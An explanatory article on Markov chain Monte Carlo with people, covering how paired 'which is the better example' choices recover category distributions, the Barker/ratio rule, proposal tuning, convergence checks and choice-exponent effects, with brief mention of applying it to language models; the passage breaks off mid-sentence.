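# Using Markov chain Monte Carlo to recover internal categories from the choices of people and machine learning models

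## Category distributions, category boundaries and the two-choice task

Markov chain Monte Carlo with people (MCMCP) is an experimental method for finding out which objects a person regards as good members of a category. The participant sees two objects, say two stick-figure animals, and picks the one that looks more like a giraffe. The computer keeps the chosen figure, makes a random variation on it and shows the two together on the next trial. After several hundred choices, the figures kept are a sample from that person's giraffe category, provided the person chooses according to a known rule. *Markov Chain Monte Carlo with People* (Sanborn and Griffiths, 2007) introduced the method, and *Uncovering mental representations with Markov chain Monte Carlo* (Sanborn, Griffiths and Shiffrin, 2010) developed it in detail. Physicists devised the underlying algorithm, Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC),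 in the 1950s to draw random samples from probability distributions too complicated to sample directly. MCMCP uses a human judgement at the step where the algorithm normally evaluates a formula.

The task is still in use. In *PriorProbe* (2026), participants see the name of an emotion and two computer-generated faces, then pick the face that better fits the emotion. *Probing Perceptual Priors of MLLMs via Gibbs Sampling with Interpretable Generative Controls* (2026) replaces the human participants with a multimodal language model, which takes in pictures as well as text.

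According to the definition in *Categorization* (Lupyan, 2026), categorization involves treating different things as the same. But some members of a category are usually better examples than others, as with giraffes, and a description of the category has to record this. Suppose that a few numbers, such as neck length, tail angle and leg length, describe every object an experimenter could show. Each possible stimulus is then a point x in a space with one dimension per number. The category distribution, p(x|c), gives how probable or typical the person studied considers each stimulus x to be for category c.

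A category can be treated as a probability distribution even if people don't carry probabilities in their heads. Many psychological theories instead give each object a degree of similarity to the category, which is never below zero. Dividing each of these degrees by their total gives what is formally a probability distribution, which a researcher can sample like any other. Sanborn and colleagues aim to recover the combined product of what a person has stored about a category and the mental processes that act on that store when the person judges, and they do not claim to separate the two.

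A category distribution has a centre, which is the average member, and a spread, which may be wide along one dimension and narrow along another. It may have one peak or several. The distribution for apples, for example, may have several, because red and green apples are both good examples while apples of the muddy colours in between are not. When there are several peaks, the average of all good members can be a poor member, so reporting only the centre misdescribes the category.

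A category boundary, unlike a category distribution, is defined only for a pair of categories, as the set of stimuli at which the chooser is undecided between them. The boundary between giraffes and horses differs from the boundary between giraffes and dogs, while p(x|giraffe) involves no second animal. The side of the boundary a figure falls on is also a poor guide to how good a member of the category it is. A stick figure with a neck four times the length of its body is a bad example of a giraffe, but most people made to choose between giraffe and horse would call it a giraffe without hesitating, because it looks so little like a horse.

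### One central example or many remembered ones

Psychologists have argued for decades over what kind of distribution people have. In the prototype account, a person stores one central example of the category, often taken to be the average of the members seen so far, and judges a new object by its similarity to that example. In the exemplar account, a person stores the individual members and judges a new object by adding up its similarities to all of them. Each similarity falls off with distance, typically exponentially. Ashby and Alfonso-Reese showed in 1995 that both accounts correspond to ways of estimating p(x|c). The exemplar account corresponds to placing a small hump on every remembered example and adding the humps, which can produce a distribution of any shape. The prototype account corresponds to assuming a fixed form, usually a single hump, and estimating its location.

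Treating prototype and exemplar models as probability distributions lets researchers use a distribution's shape to test claims about how people store categories in memory. Several well-separated peaks are evidence against a simple prototype model, but a single peak is consistent with either model. Sanborn and colleagues point out that an exemplar model also has a single peak when its stored examples lie close together.

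### What labels leave undetermined

The most common way to study categories is to show one stimulus at a time and ask which category it belongs to. Researchers can find the boundary between categories from such data but not the centre of a category, as a small calculation shows.

Take stimuli that vary along one dimension and two equally common categories, A and B. Let both be Gaussian, that is, bell-shaped, with the same variance v, and let A have its centre at −m and B at +m. By Bayes' rule the odds that a stimulus x belongs to B rather than A are the ratio of the two bell curves at x. Taking the logarithm,

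log odds = [(x + m)² − (x − m)²] / 2v = 2mx/v.

The squared terms cancel, so the log odds depend on m and v only through the ratio m/v. They are 2x when m = 1 and v = 1, and also when m = 2 and v = 2, even though the centres are twice as far apart in the second case. Someone who gives each label with the probability these odds imply will have the same response probabilities for every stimulus in both cases, so no number of trials can distinguish them.

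| Stimulus x | Probability of label B, either case | Typicality for B if m = 1, v = 1 | Typicality for B if m = 2, v = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| 5 | above 0.999 | 0.0003 | 0.11 |

Typicality here is the height of B's curve as a fraction of its peak. At x = 5 the label is almost certain in both cases, but the stimulus is a moderately typical B in one and a very atypical B in the other.

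The ambiguity is worse in more dimensions. Sanborn and colleagues prove in an appendix that each coordinate of the centre can be multiplied by its own factor without changing the log odds, as long as the variance along that coordinate is multiplied by the same factor. (One sentence of the printed proof divides the variance by the factor, but the algebra requires multiplication, as in the proof's final equation.) For example, let B have its centre at (1, 1) with variances 1 and 1, or at (1, 4) with variances 1 and 4, and let A be its mirror image through the origin. The log odds are 2x₁ + 2x₂ in both cases. So the labels do not even determine the direction in which the centre lies when we assume that both categories are Gaussian with equal spread. For a natural category, nobody knows whether that assumption holds.

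The average of the stimuli labelled B depends on which stimuli the experimenter showed, so it cannot be taken as the centre of the category. For the chooser in the table, this average is about 1.4 when the stimuli are spread evenly from −3 to 3, and about 5.0 when they are spread evenly from −10 to 10. The problem arises for categories that participants learned outside the laboratory, such as cats, but not for categories taught in the laboratory, where the experimenter knows every example the participant has met.

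The reverse inference is possible, because the two distributions and an assumption about how the person decides between them determine the boundary. In machine learning, a generative description gives p(x|c) for each category, while a discriminative description gives only the rule that maps a stimulus to a label.

Another reason to care about centres comes from studies that Sanborn and colleagues cite, in which the boundaries between colour words vary a good deal across cultures but the best examples of the colours vary little. If that holds generally, boundary data depend heavily on the context in which the question is asked.

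### Classification images

The most developed labelling method is the classification image, which began in hearing research but has been used mostly in vision. On each trial, the experimenter hides a faint target in new random noise, and the participant gives one of two answers. *Using auditory classification images for the identification of fine acoustic cues* describes the simplest analysis, which averages the noise fields that preceded the first answer and subtracts the average of those that preceded the second. The result is a map of how each pixel influenced the decision. It is positive where extra brightness pushed the participant towards the first answer, and close to zero at pixels the participant ignored, because the noise there averages out.

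*Optimal methods for calculating classification images*, by Murray, Bennett and Sekuler, describes the model of the observer behind the classification image. In this model, the observer compares the stimulus with an internal template by multiplying each pixel by a weight and adding up the results, perhaps with some internal noise, and answers according to the total. If people work like this, the classification image is an unbiased estimate of the weights. *Observer efficiency in free-localization tasks with correlated noise* calls this a strong assumption and warns that the image may be distorted by an amount that depends on how badly the assumption fails.

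In *Visual noise reveals category representations*, Gold, Cohen and Shiffrin tested whether observers use one template for a whole category or a separate template for each of its members. A white square appeared under heavy noise in one of four positions, two above the point where the observer looked and two below, and the observer reported only "top" or "bottom". An observer with one template per category, light in both upper positions for "top", gives noise in those two positions equal weight wherever the square was. An observer with a separate template for each position gives more weight to noise where the square was. The experimenters sorted the noise by the square's position as well as by the answer, because a single image pooled over left and right would have blurred the separate templates into one. The four observers, with 4,000 trials each, weighted the square's own position about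 two and a half times as heavily as its neighbour, whereas the one-template model predicts equal weights. On 135 trials the two models made strongly opposed predictions, and the observers' answers matched the multiple-template model on 113 of them.

That is good evidence against a single template in this task. A second experiment, with striped patterns, also produced images that one template per category could not explain. But in that experiment the multiple-template model predicted individual answers only slightly better than the competing model, and Gold and colleagues say they are not drawing a general conclusion about prototypes and exemplars.

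Even when the linear assumption holds, the weights do not show what a typical member looks like. For the Gaussian categories above, the best weights depend on each centre divided by its variance. This ratio is the same for the two cases in the table, so their classification images would be the same. The technique is efficient, however. Researchers have used it to estimate linear boundaries between images of 10,000 pixels, a task for which Sanborn and colleagues consider their own method impractical.

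### Rating stimuli, and why random ones waste trials

The most direct way to learn how typical a stimulus is of a category is to ask people. Psychologists have long collected typicality ratings, which do provide information about p(x|c) itself, but the experimenter has to decide which objects to show. A well-chosen set is enough if the experimenter already knows roughly where the category lies. Without that knowledge, choosing objects at random fails unless the space is small.

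If a category covers a third of the range along each dimension, one in three random stimuli belongs to it in one dimension. In nine dimensions the share is (1/3)⁹, or about one in 20,000, and a participant who rated a thousand random figures would most likely never see a member. Real categories can be this small. The animal shapes that Sanborn and colleagues measured in a nine-dimensional space filled between 0.002% and 0.006% of it, so participants would rate nearly all random figures as non-members.

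A better procedure would use the answers already given to decide what to show next. Sanborn and Griffiths proposed their method to get the information in typicality ratings without the waste, though in 2007 they said the gain in efficiency was theoretical and still needed an empirical test.

### The binary choice and the chain it makes

In a binary choice, the participant sees two stimuli and one category name, and picks the better example. This reverses the labelling task, which presents one stimulus and two names. In the two cases in the table, participants could be asked whether x = 1 or x = 2 is the better example of B. If people choose each stimulus in proportion to its typicality, a person whose B is centred at 1 picks x = 1 on 62 per cent of trials, while a person whose B is centred at 2 picks it on 44 per cent. A modest number of choices between this one pair of stimuli can therefore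 distinguish two people whom no amount of labelling could separate.

In MCMCP, each pair consists of the current stimulus, kept from the last trial, and a proposal, which is a random variation on it. If the participant chooses the proposal, it becomes the current stimulus; otherwise the current stimulus stays for another trial. A participant who starts from a shapeless figure tends to keep whichever figure looks a little more like a giraffe, so the comparisons gradually move towards the part of the space where the giraffes are.

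The sequence of stimuli kept in this way is a Markov chain, a random sequence in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present state. In the long run, the probability of each state in this chain doesn't depend on where the chain started, as an example with two states shows. Suppose every figure has either a long neck or a short one. On six trials in ten the computer offers the type that is not already on the screen, and a participant judging giraffes then picks the long neck five times in six. A short-necked figure is therefore replaced by a long-necked one with probability 0.6 × 5/6 = 0.5, and a long-necked figure by a short-necked one with probability 0.6 × 1/6 = 0.1. If the first figure has a short neck, the probability that the current figure has a long neck starts at 0 and becomes 0.5, 0.7, 0.78 and 0.81 over the first four trials. If the first figure has a long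 neck, the probability starts at 1 and becomes 0.9, 0.86, 0.84 and 0.84. Both sequences approach 5/6, or about 0.83.

That limit is the chain's stationary distribution, the share of time the chain spends in each state in the long run, whatever its starting point. The chain keeps moving as the participant accepts and rejects figures, but these proportions settle. This happens when the chain can get from any state to any other and does not go round in a fixed cycle. The early states still depend on the starting point, so experimenters discard them.

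In the example, the long-run share of long necks equals the participant's preference for them, five in six. If the same holds for thousands of possible figures instead of two kinds, an experimenter can infer a category distribution from the stimuli a person keeps, without knowing beforehand where in the space to look. Unlike labels, the kept stimuli show which figures the person considers good members of the category, because they are dense where the category is strong and sparse where it is weak.

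## How a series of binary choices becomes a sample

The two-state chain of giraffe necks settled at five in six, which matches the participant's own preference. A short proof shows that the same happens with any number of stimuli, as long as the computer makes its proposals in the right way and the participant chooses by the ratio rule.

### The procedure

Sanborn and Griffiths run a chain as follows.

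1. Start from any stimulus x.
2. Draw a proposal x* at random from a distribution q(x*|x), which may depend on the current stimulus. This distribution must be symmetric, meaning that the computer is as likely to offer x* when x is current as it is to offer x when x* is current. A bell curve centred on the current stimulus has this property, because it depends only on the distance between the two.
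3. Show x and x* side by side, in random positions and with no sign of which is the current one, and ask which of them belongs to the category.
4. Record the chosen stimulus, even if it is x again, and go back to step 2.

### Why the chain settles on the category

Imagine a very large number of identical participants running this procedure at once, and let π(x) be the share of them whose current stimulus is x. On the next trial some will move from x to x*, and others from x* to x. If these two flows are equal for every pair of stimuli, none of the shares changes. Statisticians call this condition detailed balance:

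π(x) q(x*|x) a(x*; x) = π(x*) q(x|x*) a(x; x*),

where a(x*; x) is the probability of accepting x* when x is current. Detailed balance is stricter than it has to be, since the shares would also stay fixed if participants circulated in loops. But it is easy to check, because it involves only two stimuli at a time.

With symmetric proposals the two q terms cancel, and what remains is a requirement on the acceptance rule alone: a(x*; x) / a(x; x*) must equal π(x*) / π(x). Several rules meet it. Write f(x) for the strength of stimulus x, which can be any non-negative number, such as its similarity to the category. The oldest rule, named after the physicist Nicholas Metropolis, is

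a(x*; x) = min(f(x*)/f(x), 1).

Under this rule the chain always moves to a stronger stimulus, and moves to a weaker one with a probability equal to the ratio of the strengths. The Barker acceptance rule is

a(x*; x) = f(x*) / (f(x*) + f(x)).

*Monte Carlo Calculations of the Radial Distribution Functions for a Proton-Electron Plasma* (Barker, 1965) used an acceptance formula to simulate a hot gas of charged particles. Psychologists know the same formula as Luce's ratio rule, a model of how people choose between two alternatives. MCMCP relies on this coincidence. If a participant's choices follow the ratio rule, the participant is carrying out the acceptance step of a valid MCMC algorithm without knowing it.

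To confirm that the chain settles on a distribution proportional to f, set π(x) = f(x)/Z, where Z is the total strength of all the stimuli. Detailed balance then reads

[f(x)/Z] · f(x*)/(f(x*) + f(x)) = [f(x*)/Z] · f(x)/(f(x) + f(x*)).

Both sides are the product f(x)f(x*) divided by the same quantity, so the condition holds for every pair. This makes π stationary. The share of participants at x* on the next trial is the sum over all x, including x* itself, of π(x) times the probability of going from x to x*. By detailed balance, this equals π(x*) times the sum of the probabilities of going from x* to each x. Those probabilities add up to 1, so the share at x* is still π(x*). Chains that start from a different distribution approach π, as long as the proposals can eventually reach every stimulus whose strength is above zero. When f is the category distribution p(x|c), the stimuli a participant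 keeps are samples from it. Researchers don't need to know Z, because each choice depends only on the relative strength of the two stimuli.

The Metropolis rule would not work with participants, because the stimuli are not labeled as current or proposed. Suppose one stimulus has strength 1 and the other strength 3. Under the Metropolis rule, the participant must pick the stronger one every time when it is the proposal, but only two times in three when it is the current stimulus. A participant who cannot tell which is which cannot do this. For them, a(x*; x) and a(x; x*) are the chances of picking one or the other stimulus from the same pair, so they must add up to 1. Barker's rule is the only one that satisfies both this constraint and detailed balance.

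Symmetric proposals also matter more here than in ordinary computing. As Sanborn and colleagues explain, the statistician W. K. Hastings showed in 1970 that asymmetric proposals are acceptable if the acceptance rule corrects for them with the ratio of q(x|x*) to q(x*|x). A program can apply that correction, but a participant picking the better giraffe can't, because they don't know how often the computer would have made the reverse proposal. The proposals in MCMCP therefore have to be symmetric.

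### An example with three stimuli

Suppose there are only three stimuli, A, B and C, with strengths 1, 3 and 6. The computer proposes each of the two stimuli other than the current one with probability 1/2. The participant follows the ratio rule, so the probability of a move is 1/2 times the probability of choosing the proposal. If the proof is right, the chain should spend 10% of its time on A, 30% on B and 60% on C. The last column multiplies the probability of each move by the current stimulus's share of the time.

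| Move | Probability of choosing the proposal | Probability of the move | Share of all trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 3/4 | 3/8 = 0.375 | 0.0375 |
| B to A | 1/4 | 1/8 = 0.125 | 0.0375 |
| A to C | 6/7 | 3/7 = 0.429 | 0.0429 |
| C to A | 1/7 | 1/14 = 0.071 | 0.0429 |
| B to C | 6/9 | 1/3 = 0.333 | 0.1000 |
| C to B | 3/9 | 1/6 = 0.167 | 0.1000 |

Each move is exactly as common as its reverse, so the shares stay at 10%, 30% and 60%. The chain also approaches these shares quickly, even from a poor starting point. If it begins on A, the weakest stimulus, its probabilities of being on A, B and C are 0.20, 0.38 and 0.43 after one trial, and 0.10, 0.32 and 0.57 after three.

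The example also shows why step 4 records the current stimulus again after a rejection. If the experimenter recorded a stimulus only when the chain arrived at it, the record would be 22% A, 38% B and 40% C. It would omit the participant's repeated refusals to leave C, which are largely why C is the strongest of the three.

The last column adds up to 36%, the share of proposals the participant accepts. A computer using the Metropolis rule on the same three stimuli would accept 50% and still spend 10%, 30% and 60% of its time on them. Because it moves more often, each step yields more information. *Optimal Scaling of MCMC Beyond Metropolis* (Agrawal, Vats and colleagues, 2021) calculates the difference for stimuli with many dimensions, finding that the best-tuned Barker chain explores at 0.72 times the speed of the best-tuned Metropolis chain. According to *Exact MCMC for Intractable Proposals*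 (2024), earlier work had established only that the Metropolis rule is at most twice as efficient. At 0.72 times the speed, a thousand human choices are equivalent to about 720 Metropolis steps. This loss is tolerable, since the Metropolis rule isn't available with human participants.

### How far to step

In theory, any symmetric proposal distribution that can reach the whole space eventually gives the same result. But participants get tired after a few hundred trials, and the width of the proposals determines how much of the category the chain covers by then.

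If a category is bell-shaped with a standard deviation of 1 and the current stimulus is at its centre, the participant accepts a proposal 0.1 away on 49.9% of trials, a proposal 1 away on 38% and a proposal 3 away on 1%. A chain with tiny steps therefore covers little ground, even though it moves on nearly half the trials, and one with huge steps hardly moves. *Gibbs Sampling with People* (Harrison, Adolfi et al., 2020) adds that narrow proposals make a chain slow to find the peak of a category, while wide ones make it hard to locate the peak precisely.

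Experimenters therefore watch the acceptance rate. Sanborn and colleagues used pilot studies to choose proposal widths that would give a rate of about 20–40%, a target they took from a 1997 analysis of sampling from Gaussian distributions. But that analysis was of the Metropolis rule, for which the best rate is 43% in one dimension and falls to about 23% in many dimensions. Agrawal and colleagues found that the best rates are lower under the Barker rule, 27% in one dimension and about 16% in many, and that efficiency falls off faster than under the Metropolis rule when the acceptance rate is too high.

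High acceptance rates are a warning sign in MCMCP. For two stimuli of strengths a and b, offered only against each other, the long-run acceptance rate is 2ab/(a + b)², which is at most one half and equals one half only if a = b. The same limit applies to a chain over any number of stimuli. A rate close to 50% therefore means that the participant has almost no preference between the stimuli on the screen, either because the steps are too small to see or because the participant is guessing. Under the Metropolis rule, the warning sign is a rate near 100%, which very small steps produce.

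The settings that Sanborn and colleagues used in their four experiments, two with drawings of fish and one each with animal and fruit shapes, show how far the rates can vary:

| Experiment | Dimensions | Standard deviation of proposals | Acceptance rate | Discarded as burn-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fish, first | 1 | 0.39 cm | 33–35% | first 20 of 80 trials |
| Fish, second | 1 | 0.22 cm | 38–45% | first 20 of 80 trials |
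| Animals | 9 | 7% of each range | 14–31% | first 250 samples |
| Fruit | 6 | 7% of each range, plus large jumps | 2.5–15% | first half |

The steps were probably too small in both fish experiments and about right in the animal experiment, compared with the Barker optimum. In the fruit experiment, Sanborn and colleagues suspected that the proposals were too wide. They had drawn a fifth of them at random from the full range of shapes or of colours, hoping this would move the chain between separate peaks of a category. *Recovering Mental Representations from Large Language Models with Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (Zhu, Yan and Griffiths, 2024) used a similar mixture, with 90% local proposals and 10% drawn uniformly from the whole space. Such mixtures are valid because each type of proposal is symmetric.

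### Discarding the start, and knowing when to stop discarding

Experimenters call the discarded early part of a chain the burn-in. No theorem gives its length for an unknown category, so experimenters usually run several chains from widely scattered starting points and wait until the chains look alike. Sanborn and Griffiths ran three chains per participant and interleaved their trials. In the fish experiments, the three chains started from a very flat fish, a medium one and a very tall one. Interleaving also varies what appears on the screen, so participants are less likely to grow attached to a particular stimulus or tired of it.

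Harrison and colleagues distinguish chains completed by a single participant from chains in which each choice comes from someone new. Single-participant chains can in principle show how individuals differ, whereas chains passed from person to person show only what the group has in common.

In one dimension, a simple test of convergence is that every chain must cross another, since chains sampling from the same distribution will eventually cross. Most participants in the fish experiments needed about 20 trials per chain to pass. Sanborn and Griffiths call the test necessary but not sufficient. It is weak because a chain climbing from below crosses one descending from above as soon as they meet, before either has explored the category. Even so, eight of the fifty participants in the second fish experiment failed it, and the researchers excluded their data.

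In nine dimensions, paths can pass each other without crossing. For the animals, Sanborn and colleagues projected the chains onto the plane that best separated a participant's four animal categories, then removed early samples until the chains looked the same. Statisticians call this the thick pen technique, because the chains pass the test if a thick pen would cover the differences between them. The result depends on the viewer's judgement and on a two-dimensional picture of a nine-dimensional space.

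The Gelman–Rubin statistic, written R̂, puts a number on the comparison. It is the standard deviation of all the samples pooled together, divided by the typical standard deviation within a single chain. For long chains it comes to

R̂ = √(1 + V/W),

where V is the variance of the chains' averages and W is the average variance within a chain. If the chains cover the same ground, V is close to zero and R̂ is close to 1. Many researchers accept any value up to 1.1, and Zhu and colleagues applied that threshold to chains of choices made by the language model GPT-4.

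A threshold of 1.1 is lenient. Suppose three long chains of neck lengths each have a standard deviation of 1 cm, and their averages are 3.6, 4.0 and 4.4 cm. Then V is 0.16 and R̂ is 1.08, so the chains pass, although the two outer averages are 0.8 standard deviations apart. Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues (2019), in *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization*, recommend a limit of 1.01 and at least four chains. They found that R̂ can drop below 1.1 well before convergence, for instance if the early trials pull all the chains towards the middle of the distribution and later ones spread them out again. This is a risk for MCMCP, where scattered chains begin by moving towards the category. In their simulations, the usual R̂ also did not detect when one chain in four had only a third of the variance of the others, because it compares the chains' averages, not their spreads. They propose a version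 based on ranks that detects this.

R̂ also checks only one dimension at a time. *On the use of a local R̂ to improve MCMC convergence diagnostic* (2022) points out that chains can pass on every dimension and still differ in how the dimensions relate to each other. For example, one chain of animals might pair long necks with long legs while another pairs long necks with short legs, and checking neck length and leg length separately would not reveal the difference.

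### What a thousand dependent samples are worth

Successive samples resemble each other, since each is either the previous stimulus or a variation on it. In the example with three stimuli, an independent draw would be C 60% of the time. But if C is the current stimulus, the chance that the stimulus will be C is 76% after one trial, 67% after two and 63% after three. With small steps in a large space, this dependence lasts much longer.

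Correlation between successive samples doesn't bias their average as an estimate of the category's centre, but it makes the estimate less precise than the number of samples suggests. The effective sample size is the number of independent draws that would give an equally precise estimate. If the correlation between samples shrinks by a constant factor r with each trial, n samples are equivalent to about n(1 − r)/(1 + r) independent ones. Each participant in the fish experiments contributed 180 samples after burn-in. With r = 0.8, these would be equivalent to 20 independent samples.

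An experimenter who entered all 180 samples into a significance test as separate observations would find differences that aren't there. Sanborn and colleagues suggest using the effective sample size instead, or keeping only every nth sample so that those left are nearly independent. They kept every sample in their experiments, but to compare groups in the fish experiments, they computed one average and one standard deviation per participant and tested those, which avoids the problem.

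Vehtari and colleagues advise an effective sample size above 400 before trusting R̂ or the accompanying estimates of precision. Computers reach that size in moments, but a single participant in a half-hour session does not. Convergence checks on an individual's chains are therefore rough, and claims about one person's category need more caution than claims about a group.

### Proposals beyond the edge

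Every stimulus space has limits. For example, a neck can't have negative length, and a screen can't show every colour. When the current stimulus is near a limit, some proposals fall outside it. Sanborn and colleagues warn that redrawing until a proposal lands inside breaks detailed balance, because it cuts off the proposal distribution at the limit and scales up the rest.

Suppose three stimuli in a row fit a category equally well, and the computer proposes the left or right neighbour of the current stimulus with probability 1/2 each. The participant has no preference and accepts half of all proposals. The chain should spend a third of its time on each stimulus. But if the computer redraws whenever a proposal falls off the end, it always proposes the middle stimulus from either end, while from the middle it proposes each end only half the time. The chain then moves from an end to the middle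 with probability 1/2 and from the middle to that end with probability 1/4. As a result, it spends half its time in the middle and a quarter at each end, and the experimenter would wrongly conclude that the middle stimulus is the most typical member of the category.

In general, redrawing proposals that fall outside the limits multiplies the strength of each stimulus by the share of its proposals that fall within them. At an edge in one dimension, this share is about a half. In a corner of a nine-dimensional space, it is about (1/2)⁹, or one in 512, so a category there would almost disappear from the samples.

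The remedy is to reject such proposals automatically. The computer draws from the full symmetric distribution, and if the proposal falls outside the limits, it records the current stimulus again and draws a new proposal without showing the participant anything. This treats every stimulus outside the limits as having zero strength, so the ratio rule would never select it. In the example, the probability of moving from an end to the middle becomes 1/4, the same as the probability of moving from the middle to that end, and each stimulus makes up a third of the samples in the long run.

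Automatic rejections use no trials, but they can be numerous. In the animal experiment, participants made 999 choices per animal and the chains came to 1,553 samples on average, so the computer rejected about 36% of all proposals automatically. For the fruit, there were 2,001 choices and 4,650 samples, so it rejected 57%. If the reported acceptance rates include these rejections, the edges of the space partly explain the very low rates in the fruit experiment. Sanborn and colleagues used a cruder method in the fish experiments, showing participants the out-of-range fish and excluding anyone who chose one. This is practical in a 35-minute session but not when each participant spends five hours or more on the task.

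## What the method assumes about the person choosing

The proof that a chain settles on the category distribution applies to an idealised chooser. Sanborn and colleagues name three assumptions needed to apply it to real participants: they choose by the ratio rule, their category stays the same throughout the experiment, and each decision depends only on the two stimuli on the screen. People probably break all three to some extent. Some violations only slow the chain, while others shift the centre of the recovered category, and researchers can rarely tell from the samples which has happened.

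### The evidence for the ratio rule

According to Sanborn and colleagues, who cite three studies from the 1950s, the ratio rule fits people's choices well when they compare two stimuli on a single property. The rule does worse when there are more options, but MCMCP never offers more than two. The closest precedent is a 1988 study in which Robert Nosofsky asked participants to pick the better example of a category from a pair. An exemplar model combined with the ratio rule predicted how often they picked each example.

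When the strengths are probabilities, psychologists call this behaviour probability matching. Suppose a lamp lights up on the left in 70% of trials and on the right in the rest. Someone who matches guesses "left" 70% of the time and is correct in 58% of trials, whereas someone who always guesses "left" is correct in 70%. Many experiments have found matching, but motivated participants often favour the better option more consistently than matching predicts. Harrison and colleagues object that matching is a poor strategy and that a convincing theory should explain why anyone would follow it.

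Researchers can test the ratio rule without knowing any of the strengths. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024) note in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule* that the classical characterisation of the rule for binary choices is Luce's Product Rule. In the earlier example, the stimuli A, B and C have strengths 1, 3 and 6. The probabilities of choosing B over A, C over B and A over C are 3/4, 2/3 and 1/7, and their product is 1/14. The three opposite choices have probabilities 1/4, 1/3 and 6/7, and their product is also 1/14, as the Product Rule requires. To check this on a person, an experimenter would have to show the same three pairs many times. A chain in a continuous space almost never repeats a pair, so an ordinary MCMCP run does not test the ratio rule it depends on.

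A circular preference, in which a person usually chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, would be a more serious failure because it violates transitivity. No set of strengths could describe such choices, so the chain would have nothing to recover. *Extending the Bounds of Rationality* (Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers, 2006) reviews how far people obey transitivity and other principles of consistency, and which violations are robust. Its evidence concerns preferences rather than judgements about category membership.

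### Two ways to derive it

Sanborn and colleagues give two accounts of how a person might come to follow the ratio rule. Both use the log odds, Λ = log f(x*) − log f(x), which are positive when the proposal is the stronger stimulus. A perfect chooser would take the proposal whenever Λ is above zero. Suppose instead that the threshold is soft, for example because it shifts a little from trial to trial, and that the probability of taking the proposal rises along a logistic curve:

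P(choose x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Λ)).

Since e^(−Λ) equals f(x)/f(x*), multiplying the top and bottom by f(x*) gives f(x*)/(f(x*) + f(x)), which is the ratio rule.

In the other account, the decision is deterministic but the evidence is noisy. The participant forms an impression of each stimulus's log strength, each impression is off by a random amount, and the participant picks the stimulus whose impression is higher. If the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve common in models of choice, the difference between two errors has a logistic distribution, which again gives the ratio rule. Harrison and colleagues build their theory on this account, which does not require anyone to match probabilities. The participant always tries to pick the better stimulus, and the errors come from perception, thinking or, when several people share a chain, disagreement between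 them.

Whether choices come from probability matching or from noise affects how to interpret the samples. Probability matching produces the ratio rule exactly, but noise produces it only if the errors have one particular size, which the theory gives no reason to expect.

### The choice exponent

If the errors are smaller or larger than that, the logistic curve becomes steeper or flatter. The choice exponent γ describes its steepness:

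P(choose x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−γΛ)) = f(x*)^γ / (f(x*)^γ + f(x)^γ).

This is the ratio rule with f^γ in place of f, so the proof of detailed balance still works, and the chain samples a distribution proportional to f^γ. The long-run shares for A, B and C are as follows.

| Choice exponent γ | A (strength 1) | B (strength 3) | C (strength 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 19% | 33% | 47% |
| 1 | 10% | 30% | 60% |
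| 2 | 2% | 20% | 78% |
| 4 | 0.1% | 6% | 94% |

The exponent γ doesn't change how the stimuli rank in typicality, so the peaks of a category stay where they are and the highest peak remains the highest. It does change the spread of the samples. If a category is bell-shaped with standard deviation s, the samples have standard deviation s/√γ, so the category of a participant with γ = 4 looks half as wide as it is. The exponent also changes the relative heights of the peaks. If the best red apple is twice as typical as the best green one, an exponent of 3 turns that ratio into eight to one, and a short run may contain no green apples.

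Sanborn and colleagues add that the dimensions keep their order, so a category that varies more in neck length than in leg length will still appear to do so. This is true of bell-shaped categories but not of all categories. In a counterexample that is not from their paper, one feature takes the values −3, 0 and 3 with strengths 1, 8 and 1, and another takes the values −1 and 1 with equal strengths. Their variances are 1.8 and 1. With γ = 2, the first variance falls to 0.27 while the second stays at 1, so the order reverses.

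The choices alone can't determine γ, because a wide category and a decisive participant can produce the same f^γ as a narrow category and an indecisive one. Labels pose a similar problem, since a larger variance could make up for a more distant centre, but γ doesn't change the centre of a bell-shaped category. To estimate γ, an experimenter needs a category whose spread is known in advance, such as one taught in the laboratory.

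A participant who made no errors would be a poor source of samples, because the chain would move only to stronger stimuli and stop at the nearest peak. Sanborn and colleagues suggest that experimenters could make use of a low exponent γ. Participants with a low γ accept weak stimuli more often, so their chains can cross the gap between red and green apples. Statisticians do something similar on computers by running chains at several "temperatures", which correspond to different exponents, and swapping their states. Different instructions or rewards might change the exponent in people, but Sanborn and colleagues offer this only as an idea.

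### If the noise is Gaussian

The Gumbel distribution is mathematically convenient, but errors that add up from many small sources are more likely to be Gaussian. If they are, the ratio rule doesn't hold exactly for any γ. Harrison and colleagues expect little harm from this because the two kinds of noise have similar shapes. A calculation not in their paper supports this expectation, but it also shows that detailed balance fails.

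Suppose three stimuli have log strengths 0, 1 and 2, and the noise on the difference between any two has a standard deviation of 1. The participant picks the stronger of two stimuli on 84.1% of trials when they are one unit apart (log odds of 1.67) and on 97.7% when they are two units apart (log odds of 3.76). Under detailed balance, these log odds would be the logarithms of ratios between the stimuli's long-run shares, so the log odds for the two single steps from weakest to strongest would add up to the log odds for the double step. They add up to 3.34 rather than 3.76, so no set of long-run shares can satisfy detailed balance.

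The chain still converges. If the computer proposes each of the other two stimuli half the time, the long-run shares are 2.3%, 15.1% and 82.6%. A participant with Gumbel noise and an exponent of 1.67 would produce 2.9%, 15.4% and 81.7%, so the shape of the noise changes each share by less than one percentage point. The size of the noise matters far more, since an exponent of 1 would give 9%, 24% and 67%.

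Gaussian noise also makes γ vary with the difference in log strength. In this example, γ is 1.60 for very small differences and 1.88 for a difference of two units, so a participant looks more decisive when the proposals are wider. Correlated errors could have the opposite effect. Harrison and colleagues raise this possibility for neighbouring positions on a slider, but it also applies to pairs of stimuli. Any error shared by both stimuli cancels when the participant compares them, and similar stimuli probably share more error.

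### What participants take the question to mean

The ratio rule describes how people turn strengths into choices, but the strengths depend on what participants think they have been asked. In an appendix, Sanborn and colleagues analyse the question "Which stimulus belongs to the category?" as a problem in Bayesian inference. The participant assumes that one of the two stimuli comes from the category distribution p(x|c), and that the other comes from an alternative distribution g(x), which describes the non-members that might appear on the screen. If x₁ is the member, the probability of seeing this pair is p(x₁|c)g(x₂). If x₂ is the member, it is p(x₂|c)g(x₁). When both possibilities are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

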